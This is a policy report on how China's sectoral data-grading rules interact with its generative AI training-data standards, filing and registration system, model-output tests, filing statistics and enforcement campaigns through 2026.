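Size is irrelevant for most other data. Commodity figures, industry indicators and research reports become important data if their coverage, time span or precision exceeds anything the authorities have ever published and they reflect the situation of at least a whole province. For example, if a developer used supplier interviews and satellite images to compile weekly output for each steel mill in Hebei province, and the government published only monthly totals, the dataset would probably be important data. The rule therefore most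 affects the data that would give a financial model an advantage over public statistics.

Lower-quality material is less restricted. The draft's annexes class news, expert commentary, stock prices and company information that is already public as ordinary general data. The final guide adds research reports published by licensed financial institutions. However, Duan, Quan and colleagues warn that a provider who combines many such reports into something more detailed than the official figures may have to grade the result as important data.

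The guide grades Chinese inflation and output statistics as sensitive general data even after the government has published them, but grades the same statistics for other countries as ordinary, which seems odd. A dataset takes the grade of its highest item, so one table of Chinese consumer prices would make a whole corpus of public financial articles sensitive general data. This may matter little in practice, because the guide sets no protective measures for any tier and providers have to take them from other rules. None of the guide's steps is specific to AI training.

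Providers report their catalogue of important data to the authorities, who organise its formal recognition. Providers must report again if the number of entries or the volume stored changes by 30% or more. A developer that keeps adding user conversations to a fine-tuning set could reach that threshold several times a year.

### Health

Health data has two grading scales based on different principles. The national guide GB/T 39725-2020, which predates the Data Security Law, sets five levels by how widely a hospital may share data. Level 1 data can be fully public. Level 2 data cannot identify a person, and doctors may use it for research after approval. Level 4 data identifies patients directly, and level 5 covers details of conditions such as HIV. A hospital can lower the level of its records by removing identifiers.

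The Guangdong guide of May 2024 grades data by harm to the public, which gives no such automatic reduction. Besides setting thresholds for patient records, it classifies some data as important data almost regardless of how many people it covers. This includes human genetic data, including raw sequencing output, clinical trial data for medical devices in the two higher risk classes, outbreak monitoring information that is not already public, and trial data for drugs of strategic importance. For data with national coverage, the thresholds are low, at 100,000 people for treatment records and 10,000 for the biological traits of an ethnic group. A developer of a model for genomics or medical imaging would encounter these entries much sooner than one that trains on ordinary outpatient notes.

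Under the guide, a hospital needs a strict approval process to use important data for any purpose. It should mask the data, restrict and monitor access, and keep logs of its use for at least a year, or two years if the data goes to someone outside the hospital. The guide has no clause on AI, so a training project would have to meet these same conditions.

The guide is voluntary, but its clause on thresholds refers to the whole health sector. Its references also include a trial grading guide for that sector, so the drafters may well have taken the threshold numbers from the trial guide. There does not appear to be a public national catalogue.

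### Industry and telecoms

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's trial measures, in force since January 2023, sort data into three tiers. Software and IT service companies count as data handlers, as they did in the ministry's 2021 consultation draft, so the measures cover most AI developers, even those outside manufacturing. Data counts as important if it affects security in any of the listed fields, including artificial intelligence.

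Companies identify their own important and core data and file a catalogue of them with the regulator's local branch. An identification guide for the main telecoms carriers dates from 2021, and one for industry followed in 2024. Seventeen industry associations, from steel to the internet, also drafted a compliance guide for the whole field in 2024, which suggests that their members were still unsure what the measures required.

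Developers want this sector's maintenance logs, process parameters and fault reports for models that run or repair equipment. A company may use important data for this purpose if it tightens access control. Core data is harder to obtain, because if a manufacturer hands it to an outside developer, the local regulator reviews the transfer and passes the case to the ministry. The measures have no clause on AI, and the closest provision requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair.

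### Farming and science

The agriculture ministry's June 2026 draft grades data in three tiers and splits general data into two levels. It applies first to the ministry's own offices and local farm authorities, and companies may use it as a reference. Its longest annex has 23 top-level headings and hundreds of entries, some as specific as tea production and tractor repairs, but it sorts data only by subject and does not grade the entries.

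A developer who wants crop images or pest records therefore has to work through the harm analysis, and the other annexes give mixed guidance. They list a seed company's core breeding data among an organisation's interests, which suggests the general tier. They also list the security of biological resources among national interests, which suggests at least important data. The draft names artificial intelligence as a field of national security but has no rule on training.

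The *Guidelines for security classification and grading of scientific data* (2025) has been a recommended national standard since January 2025 and is meant to support sharing as much as secrecy. Data centres tend to sort their holdings by discipline, and if they protect a whole discipline as strictly as its most sensitive dataset requires, researchers get too little data. The standard instead grades each dataset by whom a leak or misuse would affect and how badly, and illustrates the method with geomagnetic data. This should help developers of scientific models, because centres that grade by dataset can release the harmless ones. However, the standard leaves the decision to the centres and does not include a list of important data.

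### Which fields have usable lists

Lin's claim was nearly true of binding national rules in 2025. That year, the Ministry of Commerce (2025) published an export list whose credit reporting entry defines important data as whatever the regulator has assessed as important, a definition companies cannot act on. The claim was too strong if it also covers recommended and voluntary documents, because the telecoms and Guangdong guides already existed. Since June 2026 it has been wrong on either reading. The guide for financial information services is more precise about numbers than the vehicle provisions.

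Outsiders still cannot consult the data catalogues of the central bank and the banking regulator, whose fields hold some of the most valuable training data. There is a case for keeping the catalogues private, since a detailed list of the data whose leak would most harm the country would also help anyone trying to steal it. But the secrecy means that developers without a licence or a regulator of their own have to rely on the grade that a bank or hospital gives its data.

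| Field | Main documents | Levels | Who grades | Usable public list of important data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 2021 provisions; Beijing export lists | One class, important data | Companies, from the published list | Yes |
| Financial information services | June 2026 guide | Four | Providers report; authorities recognise | Yes, with numerical thresholds |
| Banks and insurers | 2024 measures; 2026 opinions on AI | Three, with general data in two parts | Institutions report; regulator compiles the catalogue | No |
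| Central bank business | 2025 measures; 2020 standard | Three, plus sensitivity and availability; five in the older standard | Institutions report; central bank compiles the catalogue | No |
| Health | GB/T 39725-2020; Guangdong guide | Five in the national guide; three in Guangdong's | Hospitals and other holders | Partly, in a voluntary provincial guide |
| Industry and telecoms | 2023 measures; identification guides | Three | Companies file with local regulators | Partly, in guides; company catalogues are not public |
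| Agriculture | June 2026 draft | Three, with general data in two levels | Ministry offices and local authorities | No, subjects only |
| Scientific data | 2025 standard | Levels by object and degree of harm | Data centres and research bodies | No, worked examples only |

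## What the generative AI rules require of training data

The generative AI rules apply to developers, whereas most sector rules apply to whoever holds the data, and few of those mention AI. A handful of binding articles set general duties for developers, and two recommended standards in force since November 2025 contain nearly all the numerical criteria. These criteria mostly concern what the data contains and where it came from. The data grading tiers play a minor role, usually through a reference to another rule.

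### The binding articles

Article 7 of the Interim Measures covers both pre-training and fine-tuning. It requires lawful data and a lawful foundation model, so a company that builds on someone else's model is also responsible for that choice. Providers must also make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. Article 4 requires them to guard against discrimination when they select training data. Article 8 requires clear labelling rules, sample checks of the labels, and training for labellers.

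The Interim Measures cover only public services, so a company takes on these duties when it launches, usually after pre-training. In practice, the developer must therefore be able to answer questions afterwards about its compliance with Article 7. Under Article 19, a provider being inspected must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works. Article 19 does not list the grade of the data, though an inspector could presumably ask about it, since Article 7 also requires compliance with the Data Security Law.

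The State Council's regulation on network data has one general clause on training data, but two other articles matter more to a developer that crawls the web. Article 18 requires anyone who collects data with automated tools to assess the effect on the sites they collect from, and forbids breaking into or disrupting those sites. Article 24 covers personal information that a crawler could not avoid collecting. If a crawler picked up a page of club members' phone numbers, for example, the developer would have to delete or anonymise them. If that was technically too hard, the developer could only store and protect the data, not train on it. The article does not address models already trained on such data.

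### Two overlapping standards

China's standards bodies issued both standards on 25 April 2025. GB/T 45652 covers only pre-training and fine-tuning data. GB/T 45654, available in English as the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), covers training data in section 4, as well as the model and the running of the service. It is probably the more consequential of the two because its introduction links it to the filing and registration of public services.

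Each standard ends with instructions for checking whether a provider complies. These checks sometimes require less than the rules do, and sometimes more. GB/T 45652 also marks some checks as optional, so a developer can pass without looking for poisoned data, which an attacker has planted to corrupt the model.

### Where grading enters GB/T 45652

Four clauses of GB/T 45652 concern grading:

- Clause 4(a) requires a written security strategy for training data that includes rules for classification and grading.
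- Clause 4(m) requires a developer that uses a sector's data to protect it as that sector's regulations and standards demand.
- Clause 6.1(d) repeats the point for fine-tuning data from a specialised field, which must comply with the field's rules.
- Clause 5.2(b) requires the platforms and tools that process the data to be as secure as the level of the data demands.

For clause 4(a), the assessor reads the strategy to see whether it contains grading rules, but does not have to check whether the developer graded any dataset correctly. The 2024 draft of the standard, in CSET's translation, was stricter. It required developers to manage the training data itself through classification and grading, and the assessor had to confirm that they had done so.

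For clause 5.2(b), the assessor compares the tools in use with the developer's own security requirements for the level it assigned to the data. The developer can choose any set of levels. The maker of the medical assistant could sort its data into "open", "internal" and "restricted", put the hospital records in the last group and process them on well-protected machines. It would pass even if nobody at the company had asked whether the records were important data. The Data Security Law would still require the company to ask, but an assessment under this standard would not reveal the omission.

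GB/T 45652 does not use the terms "core data" or "important data", and it does not cite GB/T 43697-2024, the national standard on data grading. It recommends that training systems meet at least level three of China's graded protection scheme for computer systems, but that scheme grades networks and machines, and its levels are separate from the data tiers.

Clause 4(m) has more substance because it brings in the sector's own regulations and standards. For a bank, it clearly covers the financial regulators' grading standards and the June 2026 ban on using customers' names and card numbers to train generative models. Its effect on the hospital records is less certain, because a developer could argue that Guangdong's voluntary guide is neither a sector regulation nor a sector standard.

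### What GB/T 41479 adds

Important data does enter GB/T 45652 by one indirect route. Clause 4(e) requires developers to follow chapter 5 of GB/T 41479, a general standard on processing network data, the Standardization Administration of China's *Information security technology* (2022). Under that chapter, a company has to:

- encrypt or mask important data in transit;
- settle each side's security duties in a contract before sharing it;
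- approve and audit key operations such as bulk copying and downloading;
- physically destroy the storage media when it scraps them.

The chapter also requires a company to stop converting, aggregating or analysing data of any kind at once if it knows, or should know, that doing so may endanger national security or social stability. This could affect a developer whose harmless sources become revealing when combined.

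Under chapter 4 of GB/T 41479, companies should grade their data, identify important data and list it in a catalogue. GB/T 45652 cites only chapter 5, so a developer that follows the citation exactly learns how to treat important data but not that it has to look for any. The drafters may have thought the point too obvious to repeat, since the law already requires companies to identify important data.

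In 2026 a Xi'an association for measurement, standards and certification circulated a draft on data security for generative AI that is stricter than the existing rules. It would ban training on ungraded data, using it in a running model, or sharing it. It suggests level 2 or 3 out of four for training corpora, and level 3 or 4 for model weights. The draft has little authority, because compliance would be voluntary and its only drafting body is a market regulator's support centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia.

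### The 5% limit

Both standards limit illegal and unhealthy information to 5% of any source. A source can be a domain name, a data supplier or an open-source dataset. Under GB/T 45654, the developer samples a source before collecting from it and again afterwards. The developer must not collect from the source if the first sample exceeds the limit, or train on the collected data if the second does.

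An appendix to GB/T 45654 lists 29 kinds of content that count towards the 5% limit. Eight concern politics and public order, including incitement to subvert the state, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as copyright infringement and the disclosure of trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy. A site full of pirated novels could therefore fail the test even if it had no political content.

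No entry on the list refers to a data tier, so the list probably does not cover a page merely because it contains important data. An official might argue that a leaked table of strategic oil reserves falls under the entry for content "endangering national security". But that entry appears alongside incitement, separatism and terrorism, and seems to be about what a text advocates or spreads.

GB/T 45654 also calls for a filtering library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each of the eight political and public-order risks and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the developer chooses most of the list. GB/T 45652 requires separate filtering tools for each language, so a developer that adds English pages to a Chinese corpus cannot rely on its Chinese keywords alone.

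### Running the web crawl through the numbers

Suppose the medical assistant's developer samples 1,000 pages from each of two websites in its crawl. On a discussion forum, 60 pages (6%) contain illegal or unhealthy information, so the developer drops the whole forum, including the roughly 94% of pages that are fine. On a news portal, 40 pages (4%) contain such information, so the developer keeps the portal but must still filter every page. If the portal has 200,000 pages, about 8,000 are bad. If the filter catches 6,000 of them, about 1% of the remaining pages will still be bad.

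The standards don't set a sample size for this test. If the forum's true rate is 6%, a sample of 100 pages will show 5% or less about 44% of the time, and the forum will pass. With 1,000 pages, it will pass about 10% of the time. A developer that wants to keep a borderline site therefore has a reason to use a small sample.

Two further checks cover the corpus as a whole. People examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and 96% must be clean, so a sample of 4,000 can include up to 160 bad pages. Software then examines at least 10% of the data, 5 million pages in this case, and 98% must be clean. The pass mark for software is probably higher because similar software has already filtered the data, so a second pass should find little. GB/T 45654 applies both checks separately to each type of material, so a developer that also trains on images must have people examine at least 4,000 images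 as well.

The manual check's sample of 4,000 is large enough to be reliable. A corpus with 5% bad pages would pass only about once in 500 attempts. The limit on each source is not enough without checks on the whole corpus. If every site had 4.9% bad pages and the developer filtered nothing, the corpus would fail those checks even though every site was within the limit.

GB/T 45652 contains another check that fits badly with these two. The assessor samples at least 1,000 items from the pre-processed data, and the developer must already have recorded each bad item found and kept it out of training. A corpus with 3% bad pages would pass the check of 4,000 items, but a sample of 1,000 would contain about 30 bad pages, and the corpus would fail if the developer had missed any of them. The checks use slightly different terms for bad content, which may explain part of the mismatch, but a careful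 developer would still have to aim for the stricter result.

| Check | Sample | Result required | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source | Size not set | No more than 5% illegal and unhealthy information | Both |
| Whole corpus, by hand | At least 4,000 items | 96% clean | Both |
| Whole corpus, by software | At least 10% | 98% clean | Both |
| Data after pre-processing | At least 1,000 items | Every bad item on record and kept out of training | GB/T 45652 |
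| Fine-tuning data after filtering | At least 10% or 1,000 items | No known risk content | GB/T 45652 |
| Source labels on samples | At least 1,000 items per type of source | All correct | GB/T 45652 |
| Personal information in the whole corpus | At least 4,000 items | Consent or another legal ground for every case | GB/T 45654 |
| Share of each source | All sources of one data type | At least 1% | GB/T 45652 |

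### The 1% rule

The last row of the table covers clause 5.1(e) of GB/T 45652, which requires several sources for each type of data, such as code, images or text in one language. Each source must make up at least 1% of its type. Taken literally, this allows no more than 100 sources per type. In the example crawl, only websites with at least 500,000 pages would qualify. The average site has 10,000, so the developer would have to discard nearly all the sites.

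The drafters can hardly have meant this, because the clause exists to make data more varied. They may have wanted to stop developers from counting a token few pages as a second source. The check that accompanies the clause supports a narrower reading, in which the rule covers the open-source datasets a developer collects but not the developer's own crawl. The check's expected result is at least two open-source datasets for each type, with none below 1%. Even on this reading, the rule would be awkward for a developer adding a small, carefully made dataset to several large ones.

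The clause gives "internet websites", partner organisations and users as examples of who can supply data, so it could also be read as treating all websites together as one source. That reading fits poorly with GB/T 45654, under which a single domain name can be a source. It would also make the 5% limit almost useless, since one sample could clear the whole web. GB/T 45654 calls only for multiple sources and sets no minimum share, and the 2024 draft of GB/T 45652 did the same.

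The 5% and 1% rules give developers opposing incentives. If the dropped forum's bad pages were mostly on one board with its own web address, a developer could keep the rest by treating each board as a separate source, but smaller sources are less likely to reach 1%. A developer could also download an open-source corpus that already contains the forum. If the corpus as a whole was under 5%, the forum's pages would get in, subject only to the filter.

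### Foreign data

Both standards allow foreign training data but require developers who use it to mix in a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data, a term neither standard defines. GB/T 45652 also requires the two to be in the same training batch. The assessor checks the training records to see whether the developer has combined them, and a developer with no foreign data passes this check automatically.

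"Foreign" (境外) refers to where the data comes from, whatever its language, and CSET's translators note that it includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. A Chinese-language health column from a Taipei newspaper is foreign, while an English article from the state news agency is domestic. "Batch" is also unclear. Engineers usually use it to mean the small group of examples that a model processes in one step, perhaps a few thousand passages. But the standard also calls for developers to isolate batches from one another for security, which suggests larger portions of the corpus. A developer that shuffles its data thoroughly can easily satisfy either reading.

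The policy seems to have had two aims from the start. In October 2023, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an early draft of what became GB/T 45654, required providers to include more foreign-language content. Models need English text to perform well, and the mixing rule presumably keeps foreign views from dominating what they learn. The rule does not depend on the foreign data's tier.

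### Provenance, consent and copyright

GB/T 45652 requires a record of where all outside data came from. For a web page, the record is its address; for data from another organisation, it is the name of the dataset and the supplier, with a valid contract or licence; and for users' input, it is the name of the service, the user's identifier and a record of authorisation. Each training sample must have a label with this information. Each of the medical assistant's 1.5 million hospital records would therefore need a label naming the hospital that supplied it.

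Developers may not collect data that others have declared off limits. GB/T 45654 gives the example of a site that uses the robots protocol, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid. If a developer trains on content reached through a list of links, the standard treats that as the developer's own collection, so a company is responsible for the images in a dataset even if it downloaded only their addresses. Developers may not use data from a commercial supplier that cannot vouch for the data's source, quality and safety. Users must be able to opt out of having their input used for training, and if the option is in a menu, it should take no more than four clicks to reach.

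Both standards repeat the legal rules on consent to the use of personal information. Unlike the content checks, which allow some failures, the check on personal information requires a legal basis for every piece of it found in 4,000 items chosen at random from the whole corpus. This is demanding for a web crawl, because ordinary pages are full of people's names. The Personal Information Protection Law allows reasonable use of information that people have lawfully made public, which probably covers many of these pages. But the matching check in GB/T 45652 calls for a record of authorisation and does not mention other grounds. A developer cannot obtain consent from everyone named on 50 million pages, so it would have to hope that the assessor applies the law rather than the wording of the check.

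On copyright, GB/T 45652 requires a responsible manager, a complaints channel, and a search for major infringement risks before training. Developers may not use infringing material they find, but because the ban covers only what they find, they have little reason to look closely. Courts may be stricter than the standard. 叶, 赵 和 陆 (2026), in *AI 纠纷解决（二）*, a note from the law firm Han Kun, warn that loading and storing protected works on a server for training may well infringe the right of reproduction, and that large-scale scraping of a platform may count as unfair competition if the result substitutes for the platform's own service. CSET's translators doubt how enforceable the stricter parts of GB/T 45654 are, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release models.

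### Fine-tuning and annotation

Fine-tuning data has to meet all the pre-training requirements and several more. Under GB/T 45652, developers must filter out all known risk content and get a person's authorisation to keep any of their personal information. They must also check specialised data for errors and fabrications. If they train on text generated by another AI model, they must record which service and version produced it and assess the risk that the new model will learn the other model's mistakes.

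Much fine-tuning data consists of example questions with answers that people have written or labelled. The Standardization Administration of China's annotation standard, GB/T 45674 *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), covers labelling platforms, rules, staff and verification. It took effect on the same day as the other two standards. The main duties are in GB/T 45654, which requires annotators to be trained and pass an assessment, and bars anyone from reviewing their own work. It also separates labelling that teaches a model a task from labelling that makes its answers safer.

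For the medical assistant, doctors might write model answers to patients' questions. A reviewer samples each batch, and if the answers are inaccurate, the doctors redo the batch. If the reviewer finds illegal or unhealthy information, the entire batch is void, so one bad answer could void thousands of good ones. Each safety label needs approval, and developers are advised to store these labels separately, presumably because they include examples of content the model should avoid. An annotator who reads hospital records is also handling data that may be important, but section 4 of GB/T 45654 does not mention grading.

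### What changes with the tier

The thresholds in these standards are the same for every tier of data. The 5% limit, the 1% rule, the corpus checks and the rule on foreign data apply equally to a recipe site and to a grid operator's load records. The consent rules depend on whether the data identifies someone, and the copyright rules depend on who owns it. Neither standard bans training on important data or even core data.

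The tier affects how the developer must handle the files, but it matters less when people are identifiable. Chapter 5 of GB/T 41479 requires masking or encryption in transit, approval for bulk copying and the destruction of old disks for both important data and sensitive personal information. The hospital records are sensitive personal information, so these requirements already apply. If the regulator confirmed the records as important data, the main addition would be a contract on security duties when the developer shares them.

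The burden is different for data about things or about people who cannot be identified. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on unpublished load records from a provincial power grid, which the regulator has confirmed are important data. The content checks take little work because the records are numerical and contain no incitement, and nobody's consent is needed. Nearly all the developer's work comes from the important-data tier, including the sector's rules, the security of its tools, and the controls in GB/T 41479. The State Council's regulation also requires the grid operator to assess the risk before handing over the records. The developer of a general chatbot trained on public web pages has almost the reverse burden, with most of the work coming from content checks and consent and little from the tier.

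Penalties under the State Council's regulation differ too. Regulators can immediately fine a company that neglects its duties on important data, on the same scale the Data Security Law sets for ordinary security duties. If a company neglects the clause on training data, they first issue a warning and order it to correct the problem. They can fine it only if it refuses or the case is serious, and the fine cannot exceed 1 million yuan, half the maximum for important data. In serious cases of either kind, regulators can also suspend the business.

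## Filings, registrations and penalties

Companies normally need official clearance before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. If a dataset's grade affected what developers train on or release, there should be some evidence of this in their filings, the lists of cleared services, or the penalties for breaking the rules.

### Algorithm filing, generative AI filing and registration

Algorithm filing began in March 2022, when the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect. The rules cover software that generates content as well as software that ranks search results or picks a user's next video. Rules on "deep synthesis" (artificial text, voices, images and virtual people) extended the filing duty in January 2023. Xie Shipo, Ren Zhengqi and Zhou Langxi of the law firm Han Kun explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) that the duty falls on services with "public opinion attributes" or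 the capacity for social mobilisation. A chatbot open to everyone will usually qualify. Under the deep synthesis rules, a company that only supplies the technology must also file. Article 24 of the 2022 rules gives a provider ten working days after launch to enter its details and a self-assessment in an online system.

Generative AI filing grew out of Article 17 of the Interim Measures. The article requires providers of services that can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and complete the existing algorithm filing. Regulators have since made the assessment a separate review, so a public chatbot often has two filings. Providers apply for the generative AI filing through their local internet office, and it is complete when the CAC accepts it.

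Registration is for apps or functions that directly call a model someone else has already filed, usually through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Local internet offices handle registration themselves. According to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a live app must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number.

| Procedure | Who needs it | Who handles it | When |
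|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Providers of recommendation or synthesis algorithms that can influence public opinion; suppliers of synthesis technology | CAC's online system | Within ten working days of launch |
| Generative AI filing | Providers that offer the public their own model, or an unfiled open-source model they host | Local internet office, then the CAC | Before launch |
| Registration | Providers whose app directly calls a filed model | Local internet office | Before launch, once the underlying model is on file |

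A company whose staff use AI only internally needs neither a filing nor a registration for it. The rules are less clear for companies that adapt a filed model. In *企业AI备案了吗？* (2026), Zhu Kai and Lü Pinyi of the law firm Jincheng Tongda write that adding prompts, workflows or a knowledge base ordinarily doesn't change the model's status. Substantial fine-tuning can turn it into a new model that needs its own filing, but no public rule defines how much fine-tuning is substantial. Zhu and Lü suggest considering whether the weights changed, whether the model's abilities changed materially, who controls it and who is responsible for its output.

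The fictional medical assistant from earlier sections, fine-tuned on 1.5 million hospital records, would almost certainly need a filing. But the developer could instead use a filed model unchanged and have it look up the same records while answering. The assistant would then probably need only a registration, which centres on who runs the app, which model it calls and how the operator keeps it safe. Because the records would not be training data, nobody would have to describe them as such to the internet office, even though they would have the same grade and the same public chatbot would use them. The duties on important data would still apply, but separately from filing and registration.

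### What a developer submits

A filing application consists of a form on the model and its training data, with a self-assessment report, the user agreement, the annotation rules, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions attached. The self-assessment report is the most important part. Under TC260's 2023 draft, as described in Conventus Law's commentary *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the provider or a hired third party was to assess the service against every provision, reach a separate conclusion on each and attach the evidence. Regulators may comment on the report or ask for changes. The first eleven services passed the filing process on 31 August 2023, before TC260 had published a draft of these requirements.

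GB/T 45654, the standard that now supports filing, keeps this design. For each requirement, an appendix by the Standardization Administration of China sets out what an assessor should inspect, the expected result and a verdict of compliant or non-compliant. Assessors check training data mostly by reading the developer's own records. To check the 5% limit on bad content in each source, for example, the assessor samples at least a tenth of the developer's source assessments and looks at the percentages in them. The assessor also checks the licences of at least a tenth of the open-source datasets. For bought data, the assessor samples a tenth of the transactions and looks for a contract, the supplier's commitments and proof that the developer reviewed them.

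The check for pages that the developer had no right to collect is weaker. The assessor takes 1,000 items of self-collected data, confirms that each has a collection record, and examines only 100 of them for material whose owners had barred collection. If 1% of a crawl came from sites that bar crawlers, a sample of 100 would include none of those pages about 37% of the time.

**None of these items requires the developer to state the grade of its data.** The requirements in GB/T 45654 on training data, models and services do not mention core or important data, and the standard's only mandatory reference is to a glossary of security terms. Zhu and Lü's outline of what a filing explains also omits the grade, covering only the model's origin, training data, abilities, safety measures, content controls and risk controls.

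A grade could still get into the file indirectly. A hospital group that sells records might mention it in the commitment on "source, quality, and safety" that suppliers have to give. A careful developer might also attach the security strategy that GB/T 45652 calls for, which has to include rules for grading but not the grades themselves. A reviewer who saw "1.5 million outpatient records" on the form could also ask for the grade. All of this would depend on someone's initiative. The closest thing to a graded requirement is a clause that requires services for medicine, finance, critical infrastructure and similar settings to have protection that matches the level of risk. The clause refers to the risk of the use, so it also covers a medical chatbot trained entirely on public textbooks.

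### The test of the model's answers

GB/T 45654 lists 31 risks to test for in a model's answers. Twenty-nine are kinds of illegal and unhealthy information that also apply to training data. The other two, grossly wrong answers and useless answers, apply to specialised services such as medical advice. At least 90% of sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.

The developer writes the test questions. The question bank must hold at least 2,000 and cover every language and type of output the service supports. Each of the seventeen risks concerning politics, public order and discrimination needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other fourteen needs at least 20. Those minimums total 1,130, so the developer can choose the topics of the other 870. The developer must update the bank at least monthly.

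Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, including some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, so a developer cannot pass by having its model avoid China as a topic. TC260's 2024 document, the forerunner of the standard, required a model to refuse at least 95% of the first kind and no more than 5% of the second. Specialised models may leave topics they do not deal with out of the second bank if those topics go into the first, so a medical chatbot could refuse questions on Qing dynasty history.

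One reason the pass mark is only 90%, even for content that Chinese law prohibits, is that the standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. Keyword filters and other safeguards then catch some of the bad answers before users see them. The questions are also meant to provoke bad answers, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower. The 2024 document had assessors draw at least 1,000 questions, enough to separate good models from bad ones fairly well. A model that fails 12% of the time would pass a 1,000-question test only about 3% of the time.

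The output test covers privacy better than it covers the data tiers, so a developer could leak important data through its model and still pass. If the medical assistant reproduced a patient's record, the answer would fail under the entries on privacy and personal information. But no entry would clearly apply to a model that was fine-tuned on a power grid's load records and reproduced them, except perhaps the one on trade secrets or a broad reading of "endangering national security".

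### The official counts

The CAC's running list of cleared services had 1,245 filings and 955 registrations by 31 October 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for 2025, and those for the period before can be found by subtraction.

| Period | New filings | New registrations | Total filed | Total registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
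| To end of 2024 | 302 | 105 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 | 748 | 435 |
| Jan–Feb 2026 | 48 | 46 | 796 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 | 868 | 530 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July–Aug 2026 | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| Sept–Oct 2026 | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

Filings were slow at the start of 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and its entry for March and April. They then rose to about 60 a month, compared with 37 a month in 2025. Registrations grew much faster, with nearly five times as many in September and October as in January and February. New types of service are also appearing. Seven of the filings in July and August were for AI that runs on a phone, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). One filing in September and October was for a service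 that imitates a human companion or personality.

Regional figures are patchy. In January 2026 Beijing had more than 200 filed models, 30% of the national total, and 147 registrations, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). The city also claims 35% of filings and registrations combined, which is hard to reconcile with the CAC's totals. Adding 30% of the 748 filings to the 147 registrations gives about 31% of the combined total. Guangdong, home to Tencent and Huawei, had only 47 registrations by 20 April, according to a headline listed beside Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Shanghai announced 33 new filings in two batches between late July and early September. Because local offices run registration, the gap between Beijing and Guangdong may reflect how actively each office pursues companies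 as much as how many apps they build.

These lists contain only successful applications, so they don't show how many applicants the CAC turned down, or how long the others waited and what they changed. If a reviewer made a developer delete half its corpus, or a developer dropped hospital records before applying because it feared questions about their grade, the list would show only one more filing. The counts do show that the regime has not stopped companies from launching AI services altogether, but it is unknown whether there would be many more than the 1,245 filed services without it.

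China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) reports that China has 10,740 companies working on large models, AI agents, robotics and related fields. Comparing the lists with this total is not very useful, because many of these companies build robots or sell only to businesses and so have nothing to file.

### Fines on banks

Banks receive many of the documented data fines, but headlines about them are easy to misread because a fine for, say, sending a regulator a wrong loan figure has nothing to do with data grading. 涂 (2026), in *半年罚没10.14亿元！银行业严监管态势持续升级*, counted 386 penalties for data reporting and governance in the first half of 2026, up from 172 a year earlier, making this the third most common kind of breach. The breaches mainly involved violations of the rules on financial statistics, incomplete or false regulatory data, and false accounts.

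Huo Li of the *Securities Times* counted more narrowly and found 55 penalties citing "data security" by the end of May 2026, more than in all of 2025. More than twenty were for at least 1 million yuan. Huo describes only one case in detail, in which a branch of the Agricultural Bank of China in the north-eastern city of Mishan paid 500,000 yuan for leaking customers' information and for one other breach.

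Huo also reports that, up to 2024, regulators often penalised banks for having no system of "graded authorisation" for the use of consumers' financial information, which is the closest thing to a grading offence. The central bank's consumer protection rules require a bank to decide which staff may look up what, according to how important and sensitive the information is. A bank cannot do that properly without some grading of its data. But the offence is loose control of staff access, the rule predates the Data Security Law, and a bank could comply without deciding whether any file was "important data".

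The central bank's most recent large fines are harder to interpret. In September 2026 it penalised Postal Savings Bank, Guangfa Bank, Bohai Bank and Bank of Jiangsu for breaches that included violations of data security rules. *央行4张罚单罚没超5000万，哪些领域成监管重点？* (亓, 2026) puts the total at about 50.6 million yuan, including fines on 32 employees. Each bank had committed between ten and thirteen breaches and received a single combined fine. The reports of the decisions do not specify which data security duty the banks neglected. The breach could have been a failure to grade data, as the central bank's 2025 measures require, or a missing access log.

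Outside banking, the best-known case is the CAC's fine of 8.026 billion yuan on the ride-hailing company Didi in July 2022. The CAC relied on the Data Security Law among others, but the breaches it listed concerned the collection and handling of personal information. It also cited national security risks without giving details, so the grade of Didi's data may have mattered there in ways that were not made public.

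### The 2025 and 2026 campaigns

Chinese regulators often enforce internet rules through campaigns, in which every local office looks for the same problems for a few months. In April 2025 the CAC began one against the misuse of AI. Its targets included lax management of training data, such as the use of false content, data from illegal sources and material that infringed copyright or privacy. In June 2025 the CAC reported that the first phase had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products.

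The 2026 campaign was larger. Its first phase targeted unfiled models, weak filtering, missing labels on AI-generated content and data poisoning. According to a July 2026 CAC statement carried by Xinhua, officials dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents and punished 26,000 accounts. They also took down nine open-source datasets, the most direct action against training data in either campaign. The CAC did not name the datasets or say why they were removed. If they were full of banned content, the takedown falls under the content rules, but if one contained important data, it would be the first known case of a data grade keeping a dataset from AI developers.

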